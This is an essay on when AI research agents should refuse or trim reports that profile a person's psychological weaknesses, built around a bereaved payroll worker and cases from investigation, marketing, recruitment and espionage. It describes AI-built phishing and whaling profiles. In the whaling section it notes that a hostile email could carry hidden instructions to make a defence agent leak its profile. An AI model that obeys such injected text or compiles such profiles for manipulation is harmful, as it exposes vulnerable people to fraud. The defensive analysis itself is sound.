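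Nagging and guilt trips are a problem for this definition because most people call them manipulative, yet the target nearly always notices them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) surveys other definitions. In 1978 Joel Rudinow proposed that manipulating someone means deceiving her or playing on a supposed weakness of hers. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, describes manipulation as a way of getting someone to do what she wasn't initially inclined to do. Good arguments can do that too, but his 1996 account distinguishes them from manipulation. On that account, a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of what they should be, for example by making her trust a person who doesn't deserve it. The caller who pretends to have known Joan's husband is manipulating her on all three accounts.

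None of these definitions of manipulation requires the manipulator to succeed. Rudinow's refers to a "supposed" weakness, so it covers a caller who plays on Joan's loneliness even if she isn't lonely. Susser and colleagues suggest judging a practice by whether the influencer conceals it, exploits vulnerabilities and targets individuals, because it is hard to know afterwards what moved someone. They also think that a manipulator wrongs even people who would have made the same choice anyway. They cite the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wanted to choose his own furniture even if a decorator would choose better. This part of the case for refusal therefore doesn't depend on better experiments showing that targeting works.

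Salespeople and negotiators would reply that reading people is their job. A good shop assistant notices who is nervous, and a good diplomat knows which of her counterparts is vain. Some philosophers are on their side. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation isn't typically bad, since people often use it to calm each other's insecurities and get past awkward moments. Sarah Buss makes a similar point about courtship. If they are right, an agent that won't say what Joan would respond to holds its users to a standard that almost nobody meets.

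Some reading of people is unavoidable, but not every way of reading them is acceptable. Passengers on a crowded train can't avoid bumping into one another, but that doesn't excuse a man who deliberately shoves a job rival out of the door. The harder task is to say which ways of reading people are inexcusable for the same reason.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) describes a similar problem about prices that John Locke considered. He thought a merchant with a shipload of corn could fairly charge the high local price in a town close to famine, as long as the buyers could afford it. But if anchors normally sell for £100, it would be unjust to charge a captain £5,000 because his ship is in distress and he has to pay. A marketer who advertises retirement plans to people in their fifties is responding to general demand, like the corn merchant. A marketer who times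 his call for the months after a funeral is more like the anchor seller, even if he charges the bereaved customer the same as everyone else.

The political theorist Robert Goodin's 1987 account of exploitation fits Joan's case better because it doesn't depend on price. Goodin thought that people exploit others by playing for advantage when they shouldn't, for instance when the other person is no match for them or when their advantage comes from that person's misfortune. A chess player may exploit a weak defence because both players have agreed to the game. Joan agrees to a similar game when she negotiates her salary, so the recruiter may try to guess the lowest offer she would take, but he shouldn't use the advantage that her husband's death gives him.

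*Exploitation and Disadvantage* (2015) raises a difficulty for Goodin. If people with an advantage must not press it, no matter how the other side came to be disadvantaged, someone can take reckless risks and rely on their restraint. This is a fair worry about a man who borrows heavily and then expects lenient terms, but it doesn't apply to a widow, who didn't become vulnerable by taking risks. Even in the borrower's case, an agent that leaves his panic about debt out of a file doesn't oblige anyone to lend to him cheaply.

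The salespeople's objection does show that a broader ban would be wrong. An agent can report that Joan prefers email and would like a shorter commute, and can suggest a polite opening line, without giving anyone power over her.

### What honest research needs

The investigator can ask Joan about the invoices without knowing that she misses being needed.

Some honest work requires that kind of knowledge. A police negotiator has to find out what a frightened man cares about. A family trying to stop a relative from sending money to a fraudster has to understand why she trusts him. The investigator may also say that such knowledge would help him, and he knows more about interviewing witnesses than a language model does.

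Usefulness is too weak a standard, because almost any fact about a witness might help somebody get her talking. Most people who need to know someone's weaknesses already know them personally. The family can describe their relative to the agent and ask what to say to her, which is very different from asking it to deduce a stranger's weaknesses from her posts. The negotiator is an exception, since he may never have met the man on the bridge. A developer could handle such cases by checking who the customer is and agreeing on different rules with them, as Anthropic already does for some cybersecurity work.

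The rarity of these cases is a guess. If a tenth of honest users needed the material, the case for leaving it out would be much weaker.

### The person who isn't in the conversation

Someone who asks an AI model for advice on his own diet bears most of the risk and can argue with the answer, but Joan never sees the file that puts her at risk. Susser and colleagues point out that people often discover manipulation only after it has harmed them, so a system that leaves them to protect themselves won't work.

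Nearly all research on people, including biographies, job references and most journalism, concerns someone absent. If an agent refused whenever the person was absent, it could not help investigate a treasurer who had emptied a flood-relief fund.

Absence is better understood as a reason for the agent to consider interests that nobody in the conversation is defending. Reporters do something similar when they ask the subject of a story for comment before publishing. A susceptibility profile, however, differs from other research because it becomes less useful when its subject sees it. A reporter can show the treasurer evidence of the missing transfers without weakening the story, but if the marketer showed Joan his note that she can't bear to disappoint people, he would lose most of the advantage it gave him.

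### Purposes the agent can't check

The investigator might be a stalker with a plausible cover story, and an agent usually can't tell. But librarians and hardware shops can't verify their customers' purposes either, and few people want them to demand reasons. Most users are honest, and an agent insults them if it treats them all as suspects.

An agent's report on someone's psychological vulnerabilities is useful against that particular person, whereas a library book on grief tells the reader nothing about any one person. Pharmacists sell some medicines to anybody and ask for a prescription for others, depending on how much damage misuse would do and how much trouble the check causes everyone else. The same two factors matter in deciding where an agent should stop, and they can be compared at least roughly.

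### Six tests

Developers also need a rule simple enough to train a model on, but one that only checks whether information is public would allow too much. It would correctly stop an agent from using Joan's leaked medical records, but would let it infer her loneliness from an obituary and a choir's website, because anyone can read both. Chen and colleagues analysed the reaction to a social media post about AI search tools that had compiled data on students, which drew 2,159 comments. Many commenters felt violated and helpless when AI put names and schools together, even though these were often already public.

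Judging a request by the user's stated purpose works only if he is candid. An agent should refuse a man who asks what would frighten his former partner into coming home, but it has no reason to refuse if he says he is planning a school reunion. Chen and colleagues list phishing, headhunting and personalised recommendations among the motives for profiling a stranger, and all three can start with the same name and employer. The test also rewards dishonesty, since an agent would refuse a marketer who openly explains his plan to use someone's loneliness but might help one who calls it a "customer need".

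Requiring consent works when Joan asks for a file on herself to see what a fraudster could use. Chen and colleagues built their agent partly so that people could check their own exposure like this. The requirement fails for the reporter looking into missing charity money, because a guilty treasurer would never agree. If the agent required consent only for material on weaknesses, rather than for the whole file, the reporter could still have the treasurer's financial record. But the agent can't check a claim of consent, and a candidate who badly needs a job may agree to anything a recruiter asks.

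An agent could ask whether the user will act for or against the subject. That separates a bereavement counsellor's notes from a fraudster's script, but it fails when the user sincerely wants to help. In another of Susser and colleagues' examples, your friends know that you worry about your weight and that you plan to spend the evening drinking. They post articles about the calories in alcohol, knowing that you will probably see them, and you stay sober. You agree that this was the better choice, but they still manipulated you. Joan's sister, convinced that moving would do Joan good, might similarly ask an agent which of Joan's fears would get her to sell the house. The test also fails when the user has good reasons to act against the subject, as the investigator may if Joan helped to forge the invoices.

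A fifth test is whether the document would be harmful no matter who had it. An agent can apply this test without knowing anything about the user. It would correctly refuse to write a script for someone posing as an old colleague of Joan's husband, which has no honest use outside fiction. However, it would agree to write a note saying that Joan is lonely and responds to patient callers, since a counsellor could use that note well. A stricter test, ruling out anything that would be harmful in some people's hands, would exclude too much, including Joan's work telephone number.

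The last test is whether the user could do the job without a given item, and the agent applies it to everything in its draft. For the investigator, the agent keeps Joan's role in approving invoices and removes her loneliness. The test fails if the user builds the weakness into the task, because someone who asks for "the pitch she'll find hardest to refuse" does need to know what she can't resist. The agent therefore has to consider what the legitimate aim behind the request requires. Here the aim is to sell a retirement plan, which people do every day without such a pitch.

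This last test suits a research agent best because it applies to each line of a report and rarely depends on trusting the user. Its drawback is that the agent would leave out that Joan is a widow, which the investigator doesn't strictly need to know, and he may then ring her on the anniversary of her husband's death. The agent could include a neutral line asking him to be considerate because of a recent bereavement. Even that line could help a fraudster, so it belongs only in a report for someone who is likely to contact her and whose request isn't suspicious.

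### Comparing harms and benefits

Suppose 1,000 people each ask an agent for someone's background and what that person would respond to. The figures in this example are invented. Twenty of the users mean harm. With a full report, each of those twenty has a 10% chance of cheating the subject out of $20,000. The chance falls to 6% if the agent leaves out the field that describes the subject's weakness and how to use it. It falls only to 3% if the agent refuses the whole task, because some of them will succeed without a report. A full report is worth $50 to each of the 980 honest users, and a report without that field is worth $48.

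| What the agent does | Harm to subjects | Benefit to honest users | Benefit minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the full report | $40,000 | $49,000 | $9,000 |
| Leaves out one field | $24,000 | $47,040 | $23,040 |
| Refuses the whole task | $12,000 | $0 | −$12,000 |

Leaving out the field prevents $16,000 of harm and costs honest users $1,960. Refusing the rest of the report too would prevent another $12,000 of harm but cost them another $47,040. On these figures, refusing outright is worse than writing the full report.

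The share of malicious users matters much more for refusing the task than for leaving out the field. Call that share *m*. Leaving out the field is worthwhile if

*m* × 0.04 × $20,000 > (1 − *m*) × $2

which holds when *m* is above about 0.25%, or one user in 400. Refusing the whole task is better than leaving out the field if

*m* × 0.03 × $20,000 > (1 − *m*) × $48

which requires *m* to be above about 7.4%. An agent can therefore leave out the field by default, even though nearly everyone who asks is honest. To refuse outright it needs some evidence against the particular user, such as a remark about frightening a former partner. Stated purpose is a poor test for what goes into an ordinary report, but a confession of bad intent is a very good reason to stop.

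The least certain figure is the four percentage points that the field adds to a malicious user's chances, because the experiments on targeting don't establish that exploiting a weakness adds anything. If 2% of users are malicious, leaving the field out is worthwhile only if the field adds about half a point or more.

The table doesn't include the harm that honest users can do. Suppose that one honest report in a hundred wrongly labels a candidate as fragile and costs her $1,000 in lost earnings. The field then does $9,800 of damage even if it is useless to fraudsters, which is five times what honest users lose without it.

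The result would reverse if leaving the field out cost each honest user more than about $16, because their total losses would then exceed the $16,000 of harm prevented. That might be true for negotiators, but it seems unlikely for recruiters.

Adding up dollars also lets the marketer's gain offset Joan's loss, though she never agreed to the exchange, and it leaves out any harm that isn't financial. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* describes the threat to people's autonomy as a deeper harm of online manipulation than lost money. Both problems make the table too favourable to the full report.

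### If other tools will do it anyway

Paleka and colleagues begin their paper with a 1999 remark by Scott McNealy, then chief executive of Sun Microsystems: "You have zero privacy anyway. Get over it." A marketer whose agent won't describe Joan's weaknesses could similarly argue that the refusal annoys him without helping her, since he can try another company's agent, run an open model or read the obituary himself.

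Whether an agent should leave out the field depends partly on how many malicious users would get an equally good one from another tool. In the invented example, leaving it out prevents $16,000 of harm at a cost of $1,960. If half the malicious users switched tools, it would still prevent $8,000. Leaving it out stops being worthwhile only if about 88% of them switch.

Whether an agent's refusal stops someone from getting a profile depends partly on what the alternative costs. Suppose it takes $1,000 of skilled work to set up an open model that writes such profiles, and 50 cents to run it for each person. A gang with 10,000 names pays $6,000, or 60 cents a name, which it can easily afford. A man obsessed with one woman has to pay $1,000.50 or learn to do the work himself. If somebody instead sells finished profiles for $16 each, the obsessed man pays only $16, while the gang pays $160,000 and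 may find that its scheme no longer makes money. A refusal can therefore protect some people even when it doesn't protect others.

Refusal probably has the most effect on users who aren't determined to get a profile. A marketer mostly takes the report his sales tool gives him. If it has no field for "emotional drivers", he is unlikely to set up an open model to fill one in. A recruiter who never sees the word "fragile" won't reject Joan because of it. The objection that refusal is futile doesn't apply to these users, and in the invented example the harm they do with false labels is enough by itself to justify leaving out the field.

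Researchers who understand the technology also seem to think obstacles help. According to 爱范儿, Paleka and colleagues didn't publish the details of their agent because of the risk of misuse. Other people can build their own, but withholding the details means fewer people have such an agent in the meantime.

The objection succeeds when a user can get the same material about as quickly and easily without the agent. If Joan has posted under her own name that the evenings are unbearable, an agent hides very little by leaving this out of a report for someone who has already found the post. A fraudster who picked her from the obituaries also doesn't need an agent to know that widows are often lonely. But an agent could judge which of ten thousand widows are loneliest, so refusing is more worthwhile for a long list than for one person he has already chosen.

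The objection would also hold in more cases if open research agents became as good and as easy to use as commercial ones. That may happen soon, since open models can already run simulated romance scams. Refusals by commercial agents would then do little to stop fraudsters, and the case for refusing would depend on preventing honest users' mistakes and on whether a company should take part in manipulation that it can't prevent.

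### The case against paternalism

Paternalism means overriding someone's choice for her own good. An agent that refuses the marketer in order to protect Joan isn't being paternalistic towards him, but it may be towards her. She might want a retirement plan and enjoy a long talk with the person selling it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how Sarah Skwire criticized two economists for calling various sales practices manipulative. She suspected that they did so because customers were making choices the economists considered irrational. An agent that shields widows from salespeople could make the same mistake, and would be treating Joan as fragile, which is also how the recruiter's file describes her.

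This argument gives an agent a strong reason not to refuse all help with selling to her, but only a weak reason to include a note on how to exploit her grief, because without it the marketer can still write to her and she can still buy.

Refusing Joan a profile of herself would be paternalistic. She may want to know what a fraudster would notice, and she can correct the profile better than anyone else. Because the agent can't be sure that the user is Joan, it could skip the web search and work only from what the user tells it, so that an impostor would learn nothing he didn't already know.

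People with little power may have the best complaint against an agent that refuses these requests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Patricia Greenspan's observation that people often recommend manipulation to women who can't pursue their aims openly. An employee with a bullying manager might ask an agent how to flatter him into approving her leave. Taken literally, the answer is a susceptibility profile, since it names a weakness in an identifiable person and a way to use it. But an agent that refused would be useless for much of the advice people need about living and working with one another. The agent should help her because she is describing someone she already has to deal with and has few other options. Neither reason would apply if the manager asked for a file on what each of his forty staff was afraid of.

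Another worry is who makes the rules. Someone turned down by one private detective can find another with different scruples, but when a handful of AI companies adopt the same rule, it applies to hundreds of millions of people who had no say in it. The rule can also prohibit research that the law in Ohio allows. Reasonable people disagree about where to set the limit, as did the volunteers who read AI-written files on themselves.

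According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Alan Wertheimer separated how wrong exploitation is from whether third parties should intervene. An agent that leaves out Joan's weaknesses is only declining to take part, since the marketer can still write the missing sentence himself. Declining needs less justification than stopping him would. Goodin would ask for more, since he thought people should do whatever they can to prevent others from taking unfair advantage of the vulnerable. An agent that followed him might warn Joan or report the marketer to his employer. But it would be guessing at a stranger's motives, and the users it misjudged could lose their jobs.

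The worry about a few companies' power is a good reason to keep the rule narrow and to apply it openly. An agent that silently drops a field gives its user no chance to disagree. The recruiter may also assume that the agent looked into Joan's circumstances and found nothing. If the agent states in the report that it doesn't cover her personal circumstances, he can complain, explain why he needs that information or ask Joan herself.

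## The tests applied to investigation, marketing and recruitment

Whether a user needs a particular fact depends on the job. Joan's debts, if she had any, would matter to a bank she had asked for a loan but not to a recruiter. An agent that checks its draft line by line will therefore keep different facts for different users. Investigators have the best claim to facts that the subject would rather keep private.

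### Investigation

The *Berkeley Protocol*, published by the UN's human rights office (OHCHR) and the University of California, Berkeley, sets professional standards for investigating war crimes and human rights abuses online. It tells investigators to collect information, even public information, only if it is necessary for a purpose they can state and proportionate to that purpose. These limits favour collecting items one at a time over automated bulk collection, though bulk collection is sometimes appropriate. A research agent tends to gather everything attached to a name and sort it afterwards. It would come closer to the standard if it first wrote down the questions it had to answer, then discarded any page that answered none of them.

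OHCHR also tells investigators not to collect too little, because online evidence disappears, and to test several explanations instead of favouring one. An overcautious agent could easily break both rules. If the law firm suspects Joan of approving the false invoices, the agent should report a tribunal judgment showing that a former colleague used her login, even though reporting it would embarrass the colleague.

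An agent can fairly easily check a business partner within these limits. Suppose a baker is about to open a second shop with a man she met at a trade fair. The agent may give her his company filings, past insolvencies, court judgments and any ban on his acting as a director. It should leave out his divorce and any guess about how he behaves under pressure, even though she will soon be negotiating with him. But if the divorce court has frozen the money he promised to invest, she needs to know about the order.

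A reporter investigating a powerful person can justify asking for more information, sometimes including facts about relatives. Suppose a minister's department gave a contract to his brother-in-law's company. The agent may report the contract, the minister's declared interests and the brother-in-law's shareholding, because the story is partly about the brother-in-law. The minister's daughter has no part in it, so the agent should leave out her depression even if she has posted about it. If the minister had used his office to get her treated ahead of other patients, the agent should report the favour, but probably not her diagnosis.

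The reporter may also want to know what would get the brother-in-law's estranged wife to talk. The agent should decline to analyze that and instead help write her an honest letter. Professions differ on how honest an investigator has to be. According to *Ethical considerations for open-source investigations into international crimes*, journalists are often not allowed to disguise who they are, while human rights researchers may use false personas to protect themselves and others. OHCHR accepts such personas for security, but warns that obtaining information through misrepresentation may violate someone's privacy or taint the investigation. A persona that hides a researcher's identity from a militia is much easier to defend than one designed to appeal to a lonely witness.

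### Finding someone who may be hiding

Suppose a man asks an agent to find a woman he used to live with, because he wants to return some photographs. Her address is the dangerous information, so leaving out her psychological vulnerabilities wouldn't protect her. The agent should withhold her address, employer, new surname and anything else that narrows down where she is, and it shouldn't confirm that it found her.

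Most people looking for someone they have lost touch with are harmless, but the agent can't tell which ones aren't. It can offer to draft a letter for a solicitor or tracing charity to forward if they find the person. This takes an honest user longer and may involve a fee, but it lets the person being sought decide whether to reply. If the user mentions that the person has blocked them or moved without telling them, the agent should stop helping with the search altogether.

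A court case could change the answer, because a lawyer may need to deliver papers to someone who is avoiding them. But anyone can claim to be a lawyer, so only a service that checks its customers and is itself subject to oversight should provide the address. Britain has the beginnings of such a system. The ICO's *The Association of British Investigators Limited UK GDPR Code of Conduct* (2024) records the data protection regulator's approval of a code for private investigators, which includes guidance on getting consent before sharing information in certain tracing cases. Rowe's *GDPR accreditation* reports that the regulator later accredited a separate body to monitor compliance with the code, but no such body monitors a stranger using a research agent.

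### Assessing a threat

Threat assessment often requires facts about someone's state of mind. Suppose a man has emailed a hospital three times to say that its staff will suffer for his wife's death. The assessors need to know whether he has named anyone, whether he has mentioned weapons, and whether he has recently lost his job or home. The agent may report what he wrote and when. It should leave out any diagnosis, which it isn't in a position to make, and any advice on what would humiliate or provoke him. A report that he wrote on 3 May that he "has nothing left" is more useful and easier to check than one that calls him "unstable".

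The emails justify the search. A manager who merely finds an employee odd is not entitled to the same profile, and an agent that compiled such profiles would mostly identify unhappy people who pose no threat.

Confusing two people with the same name is especially dangerous here, since armed police may act on the report. Lacsina reports that Clearview hasn't released its investigation agent to police forces and says that a person would have to verify its findings. That is a sensible condition, but to meet it, the reviewer needs more than a polished summary, including the source of each statement and the reason for thinking that two accounts belong to the same person.

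### Profiling staff to protect them

The hardest case is a security team that wants to know how a fraudster would approach its staff, because the team is asking for the same file the fraudster would want. *An LLM Agent-Based Framework for Whaling Countermeasures* (Miyamoto, Iimura and Michishita, 2026) describes a system that writes such files. Whaling is phishing aimed at people with authority over money or important systems. The system is meant to protect professors at Japanese universities, who often control research funds and whose grants, publications and collaborators are public. The researchers took the idea of a "Personalized Vulnerability Profile" from Heiding and Lermen's phishing study, in which an AI system used such profiles to write fraudulent emails.

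Four agents divide the work:

1. The first takes a professor's name, university and a list of web pages, and writes the vulnerability profile. This covers the professor's authority, colleagues, busy periods and style of replying to emails, as well as the kinds of people whose emails would seem natural.
2. The second turns the profile into ten scenarios. Each includes someone an attacker might impersonate, the attacker's goal, pressures such as urgency or authority, and the conditions in which the approach is most likely to work.
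3. The third adds inside information, such as who approves payments, and writes a defence profile with advice on what to check.
4. The fourth compares incoming emails with the defence profile, rates how risky they are and explains why. The professor decides what to do with them.

The first profile is mostly an ordinary dossier. But it might include a scenario in which the professor is likely to obey a message from the funding office at the end of the financial year, when he is too busy to check it. The profile then arguably describes a weakness and a way to exploit it, so a rule based only on content would forbid it.

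Miyamoto and colleagues wrote useful restrictions into the system's prompts. The first agent must start from the pages the user supplies and may run only a few extra searches. It mustn't follow links from one co-author to the next, or collect anything about health, politics or private life. The prompts also forbid writing phishing emails. However, anyone who runs the system can delete these restrictions.

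The researchers tried the system on two consenting members of their own group, one of them an author of the paper. They decided they didn't need a formal ethics review, partly because the material included no personal or sensitive information about third parties. Yet the profile format has fields for named co-authors, lab members and students. A student's name on a public lab page isn't very sensitive, but it is personal information, and the student never agreed to appear in a file about who an attacker could impersonate.

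There is little evidence that the profiles help. The fourth agent flagged sample emails that imitated funding administrators, and it gave a milder warning about a newspaper article sent as an attachment. The researchers didn't compare it with an ordinary email filter, or with the same model without a profile. A model told only to flag unexpected requests about money might have done just as well. If so, the security team has no good reason to create the profiles.

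*Social-HUMINT* (Casoria and Romano, 2026) tested whether a profile can predict how someone would like to be approached. The system profiled 14 cybersecurity professionals from Facebook and LinkedIn for about 16 cents each. It then gave each participant 12 questions with four personalised options, such as different ways of opening a conversation, and predicted how they would rank the options. It predicted their first choice correctly about 52% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. It did best on communication style and worst on personal interests. Nobody tried to deceive the participants, so the study measured which approaches they preferred, not whether they could be deceived.

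The study is a better model for obtaining consent than for choosing a sample size. An ethics committee approved it, and the participants were unpaid volunteers who could withdraw and were not supervised by any of the researchers. Each participant also reviewed the report about themselves, and some said this made them more aware of how exposed they were.

Joan would be in a weaker position if her employer asked everyone in payroll to agree to a vulnerability profile. Refusing might look as though she had something to hide, and European regulators generally doubt that employees can consent freely to what their employer does with their data. She also couldn't consent on behalf of her sister or her choir. The employer has authority over its own email system and payment procedures, so it can give an agent the month-end deadline and the names of the people who approve payroll changes. It has no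 comparable authority over her husband's obituary. If the employer later had to choose whom to make redundant, it would find it hard to disregard a file describing her as easily manipulated.

Even together, then, consent and an employer's authority don't justify the whole file. The agent may describe how a fraudster could exploit Joan's role, but should leave out how he could exploit her grief. Joan can explore that part herself, using only what she chooses to tell the agent, with the results going only to her. This addresses the objection that a real fraudster will read the obituary, so a defence that ignores it will miss his best approach. Her employer can also protect the payroll, whatever a caller tells her, by requiring a second person to approve every change of bank details.

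This answer could change if there were evidence that personal profiles caught many attacks that role-based ones missed. A security team might then reasonably keep them for volunteers, provided that managers couldn't see them and the team deleted them after a fixed period. The team would also have to protect them well from attackers. In Miyamoto and colleagues' design, the fourth agent has the defence profile in its instructions while it reads emails from strangers. A malicious email could contain hidden instructions to reveal the profile, and the attacker might then get the information he was looking for.

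### Marketing

Marketers usually don't need to know any individual's psychological weaknesses, because a product has to appeal to many people. The table gives an answer for the most common requests.

| Request | The agent may deliver | It should leave out | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertise to a group | Age bands, regions and common concerns | Names matched to weaknesses | The people listed asked to hear about the product |
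| Sell to a company | The company's problems and how it buys | The buyer's insecurities | The buyer has raised the matter publicly as part of her job |
| Guess a buyer's personality | Visible habits, such as short posts full of figures | A personality label and how to press on it | The buyer took a test and shared the result for this purpose |
| Ask a bereaved donor for money | Past gifts and contact preferences | How she is grieving and what she inherited | She asked for contact, for example about a memorial event |
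| Offer someone a loan | Income and debts that the applicant agreed to disclose | Shame or panic about money | A debt adviser is acting for the applicant |
| Offer someone a bet | General offers for customers who show no signs of harm | Who chases losses, and when | The company wants to stop contacting those customers |

A harmless question about a group can lead to a request to profile thousands of individuals. The marketer might ask what worries people in their fifties about retirement, which any agent should answer. If he then uploads ten thousand names and asks which of these people fear growing old alone, the agent would have to assess each person for a vulnerability. It should refuse that request, even though it sounds like a continuation of the first.

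In sales to companies, the useful facts are mostly about the company. An agent helping to sell payroll software to Joan's employer could report that the company is advertising for payroll staff and that employees complain online about late payslips. It should leave out that the finance director has missed two promotions and badly needs a success. Salespeople may object that people buy for personal reasons, and that the director's need for a success explains the purchase better than the payroll problems do. They are often right, but a seller can tell every finance director that the software will make the department look good, without knowing this history.

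Some sales tools, such as Crystal and Humantic AI, guess a buyer's personality from a LinkedIn profile and suggest how to write to them. Many use DISC, a scheme that sorts people by dominance, influence, steadiness and conscientiousness. Advice to keep an email short is harmless even if the guess is wrong, but advising the seller to push for a decision during the call because the buyer avoids conflict amounts to a susceptibility profile.

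These guesses also rest on little evidence. Even hundreds of Facebook posts are a weak guide to personality, and a work profile is much shorter and written to impress employers. Casoria and Romano's results suggest that a tool may do better at predicting how someone likes to communicate, which is also the prediction that a polite seller can use. An agent could leave out the personality label and say that the buyer's posts are brief and full of figures, which the seller can check by reading them.

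Donors can reasonably object to secret research even when the money goes to a good cause. In 2016 and 2017 the ICO fined 13 British charities for misusing donors' data, in some cases by secretly screening donors to estimate their wealth. Suppose the hospice that cared for Joan's husband wants to ask her for a donation. It may thank her for the $50 she gave in his memory and ask again. An agent could also estimate her inheritance and suggest writing just before the anniversary of his death, when she is most likely to give. Some families welcome a letter on that date, so the hospice should ask Joan whether she wants one.

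Lenders and gambling companies have a legitimate reason to look for vulnerable customers, because they may have to protect them. British gambling companies, for example, must stop marketing to customers who show strong signs of harm. But a list of these customers also identifies the people most likely to accept a free bet. An agent can make the list less useful for selling by marking each customer only "do not contact", without a score or a reason, and sending the list to the team responsible for preventing harm. If the same request also asks for a bonus offer to accompany the list, the agent should refuse to produce either.

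### Recruitment

A recruiter filling a finance job needs to know Joan's work history, her qualifications and whether she might change jobs. The agent may report all of this, including a public statement that she is looking for work. It should leave out guesses about her health or grief, which would be unreliable and legally risky.

"Desperate to leave" is a more tempting field because it seems to be about the job. Suppose the employer would normally have to offer its full budget of $80,000, but Joan would accept $70,000 to get away from a bullying manager. Knowing this would let the employer pay her $10,000 a year less. The recruiter can instead ask Joan whether she is interested, and she can decide how much to reveal.

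Her health becomes relevant if she raises it herself, for example by asking for a later start because she isn't sleeping. The agent may then help arrange the later start, but it shouldn't search for more evidence about her sleep or pass the request to whoever scores the candidates. Some jobs, such as flying an airliner, require a medical check, which a doctor carries out with the candidate's knowledge. An agent can't replace that check by reading old posts.

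### Recruiting spies

Intelligence services have written susceptibility profiles for decades. Burkett's 2013 article in the CIA's journal, *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment*, quotes wartime instructions for American officers to learn a potential agent's "interests, weaknesses, character, religion, politics, nationality" before approaching him. During the Cold War, officers summed up the reasons people spy as money, ideology, coercion or compromise, and ego (MICE). Under this scheme, debts or a grudge about a missed promotion made an official a likely recruit.

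Burkett thinks the scheme is too simple. He argues that coerced agents make poor spies because they are resentful and do only enough to avoid punishment. He would rather train officers in general principles of influence, such as returning favours and being likeable. His main example is Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who walked into the Soviet embassy in 1985 intending to sell secrets once for $50,000. The Soviet officer who received him kept him spying by showing concern for his safety. If Burkett is right, general skill with people matters more than classifying one person's weakness. But the Soviet officer was also using a fear that Ames had, so the example supports both views.

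*The Digital Case Officer* (2025), a report from the American think tank SCSP, describes how AI could do much of this work. An AI system could score people by their access to secrets and their motives, then search their online traces for emotional triggers, financial distress and grievances. SCSP treats exploiting a target's personal tragedy as an ethical red line, and wants a human officer to make the final choice of target. But it also recommends giving officers deep psychological profiles, which they can use to cross that line without further help from the AI. Human control is valuable because it makes somebody accountable to the agency, but it does little to protect the target.

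A spy could use a commercial research agent by posing as a recruiter. In November 2025 MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, warned members of Parliament that Chinese spies were approaching them through LinkedIn. According to The Independent, the Speaker of the House of Commons told members that the spies wanted to collect information and prepare for long-term relationships. PBS's *Chinese spies are trying to reach UK lawmakers via LinkedIn, MI5 warns* adds that economists, think-tank consultants and officials had received similar approaches, and that China's embassy called the allegations "pure fabrication".

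MI5 repeated the warning in June 2026 with its partners in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. CSIS's *Professional networking sites and online job platforms being used to target Five Eyes nationals* (2026) describes fake consultancies that advertise for defence and foreign policy analysts. Many applicants have no direct access to secrets, but the supposed employer presses them for information that isn't public and combines it with other material. ICIJ's *Chinese spies are posing as recruiters to target officials and journalists* says one supposed consultancy also offered ICIJ reporters $300 an article and then moved the conversation to WhatsApp.

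These approaches often start with money and flattery, which work without any research into the target, so an agent that left out people's debts and grudges would slow such a recruiter only a little. The agent may still list published experts on naval policy for anyone, since conference organisers need such lists too. It should refuse to search for people who have both access to sensitive information and a personal weakness, such as former naval officers with money troubles. A genuine consultancy doesn't need such a search. A government's own intelligence service may say it does, but it should negotiate that with the developer.

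### Extremist and trafficking recruiters

Extremist groups and traffickers often look for people who have nobody to miss them or talk them out of joining. An agent should refuse to find specific people who are isolated, homeless or estranged from their families, however the user describes the opportunity on offer. Such a request may have no legitimate part for the agent to complete. A youth club that wants to reach lonely teenagers can advertise in schools and doesn't need a list of their names.

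People trying to prevent recruitment might make a very similar request. To use invented figures, suppose that 10 of the 100,000 young people in a city are being drawn into an extremist group. A model that detects 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else would flag 8 of them and about 5,000 young people who aren't involved. The list would be nearly useless for prevention, but it would greatly help a recruiter looking for angry or lonely teenagers.

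An agent can help much more when someone already knows the person they are asking about. If a father says that his son has dropped his friends and talks constantly about a new group, the agent may explain common warning signs, suggest how to keep the conversation open and point him to a local support service. Its help should not include a secret search of the son's accounts, which could destroy the trust the father needs. If he has found a message arranging for his son to meet a stranger that night, the agent should immediately tell him to call the police.

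### Stopping partway

An agent has often done most of the legitimate research by the time it notices that a report is becoming a susceptibility profile. It should finish the legitimate part, because the marketer still needs to know where Joan works and the investigator still needs to know who approved the invoices.

The agent should then tell the user what kind of material the report leaves out, without revealing what it found. "I left out her recent bereavement" would defeat the purpose. Even "I left out her personal circumstances" reveals something if the agent says it only when it has found a weakness, so it should give the same notice in every report of that kind, even when it found nothing. The agent should also check its list of sources, because a marketer could learn nearly as much from a link to the obituary as from the omitted field.

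Asking about the user's purpose is worthwhile only if the answer could change what the agent does. The hospital can paste in the threatening emails, which would justify a search. No answer from the marketer would justify telling him what Joan can't resist, so asking would waste his time and invite him to make something up.

An agent that works with other agents can also leak details it left out of its report. If it passes its full notes to a writing tool or saves them in a customer database, the next agent may put Joan's loneliness back into the file. The first agent should pass on only the finished report, and it should not write search terms or a prompt that would let another model recover the omitted details.

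Suppose the marketer asked for background on Joan and "the pitch she'll find hardest to refuse", and the agent has read the company's website, the choir's site and the obituary. It could reply:

> Joan Tranter runs the payroll at a regional building-supplies company, which lists her work email address on its staff page. According to the company's website, employees can join a workplace pension, so she may want to know how your plan compares. I'd start the email with what the plan costs, who it suits and where you got her address. I'd also check whether you need her consent before you send anything, since many countries require it for advertising to individuals. I've left out her personal life and what might make her easier to persuade, as I do in all sales research on private individuals, so you can't infer anything about her from the omission. If you send me the details of the plan, I can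 draft an email that would suit anyone comparing pensions.

The investigator's version would contain Joan's role in approving invoices instead of the pension advice. The recruiter's version would contain her work history and a suggestion to ask her what she wants from a new job.

If the marketer says Joan is an old friend and he only wants to be tactful, the agent can offer to help him write a kind letter based on what he already knows about her, but it still shouldn't tell him what it read in the obituary.
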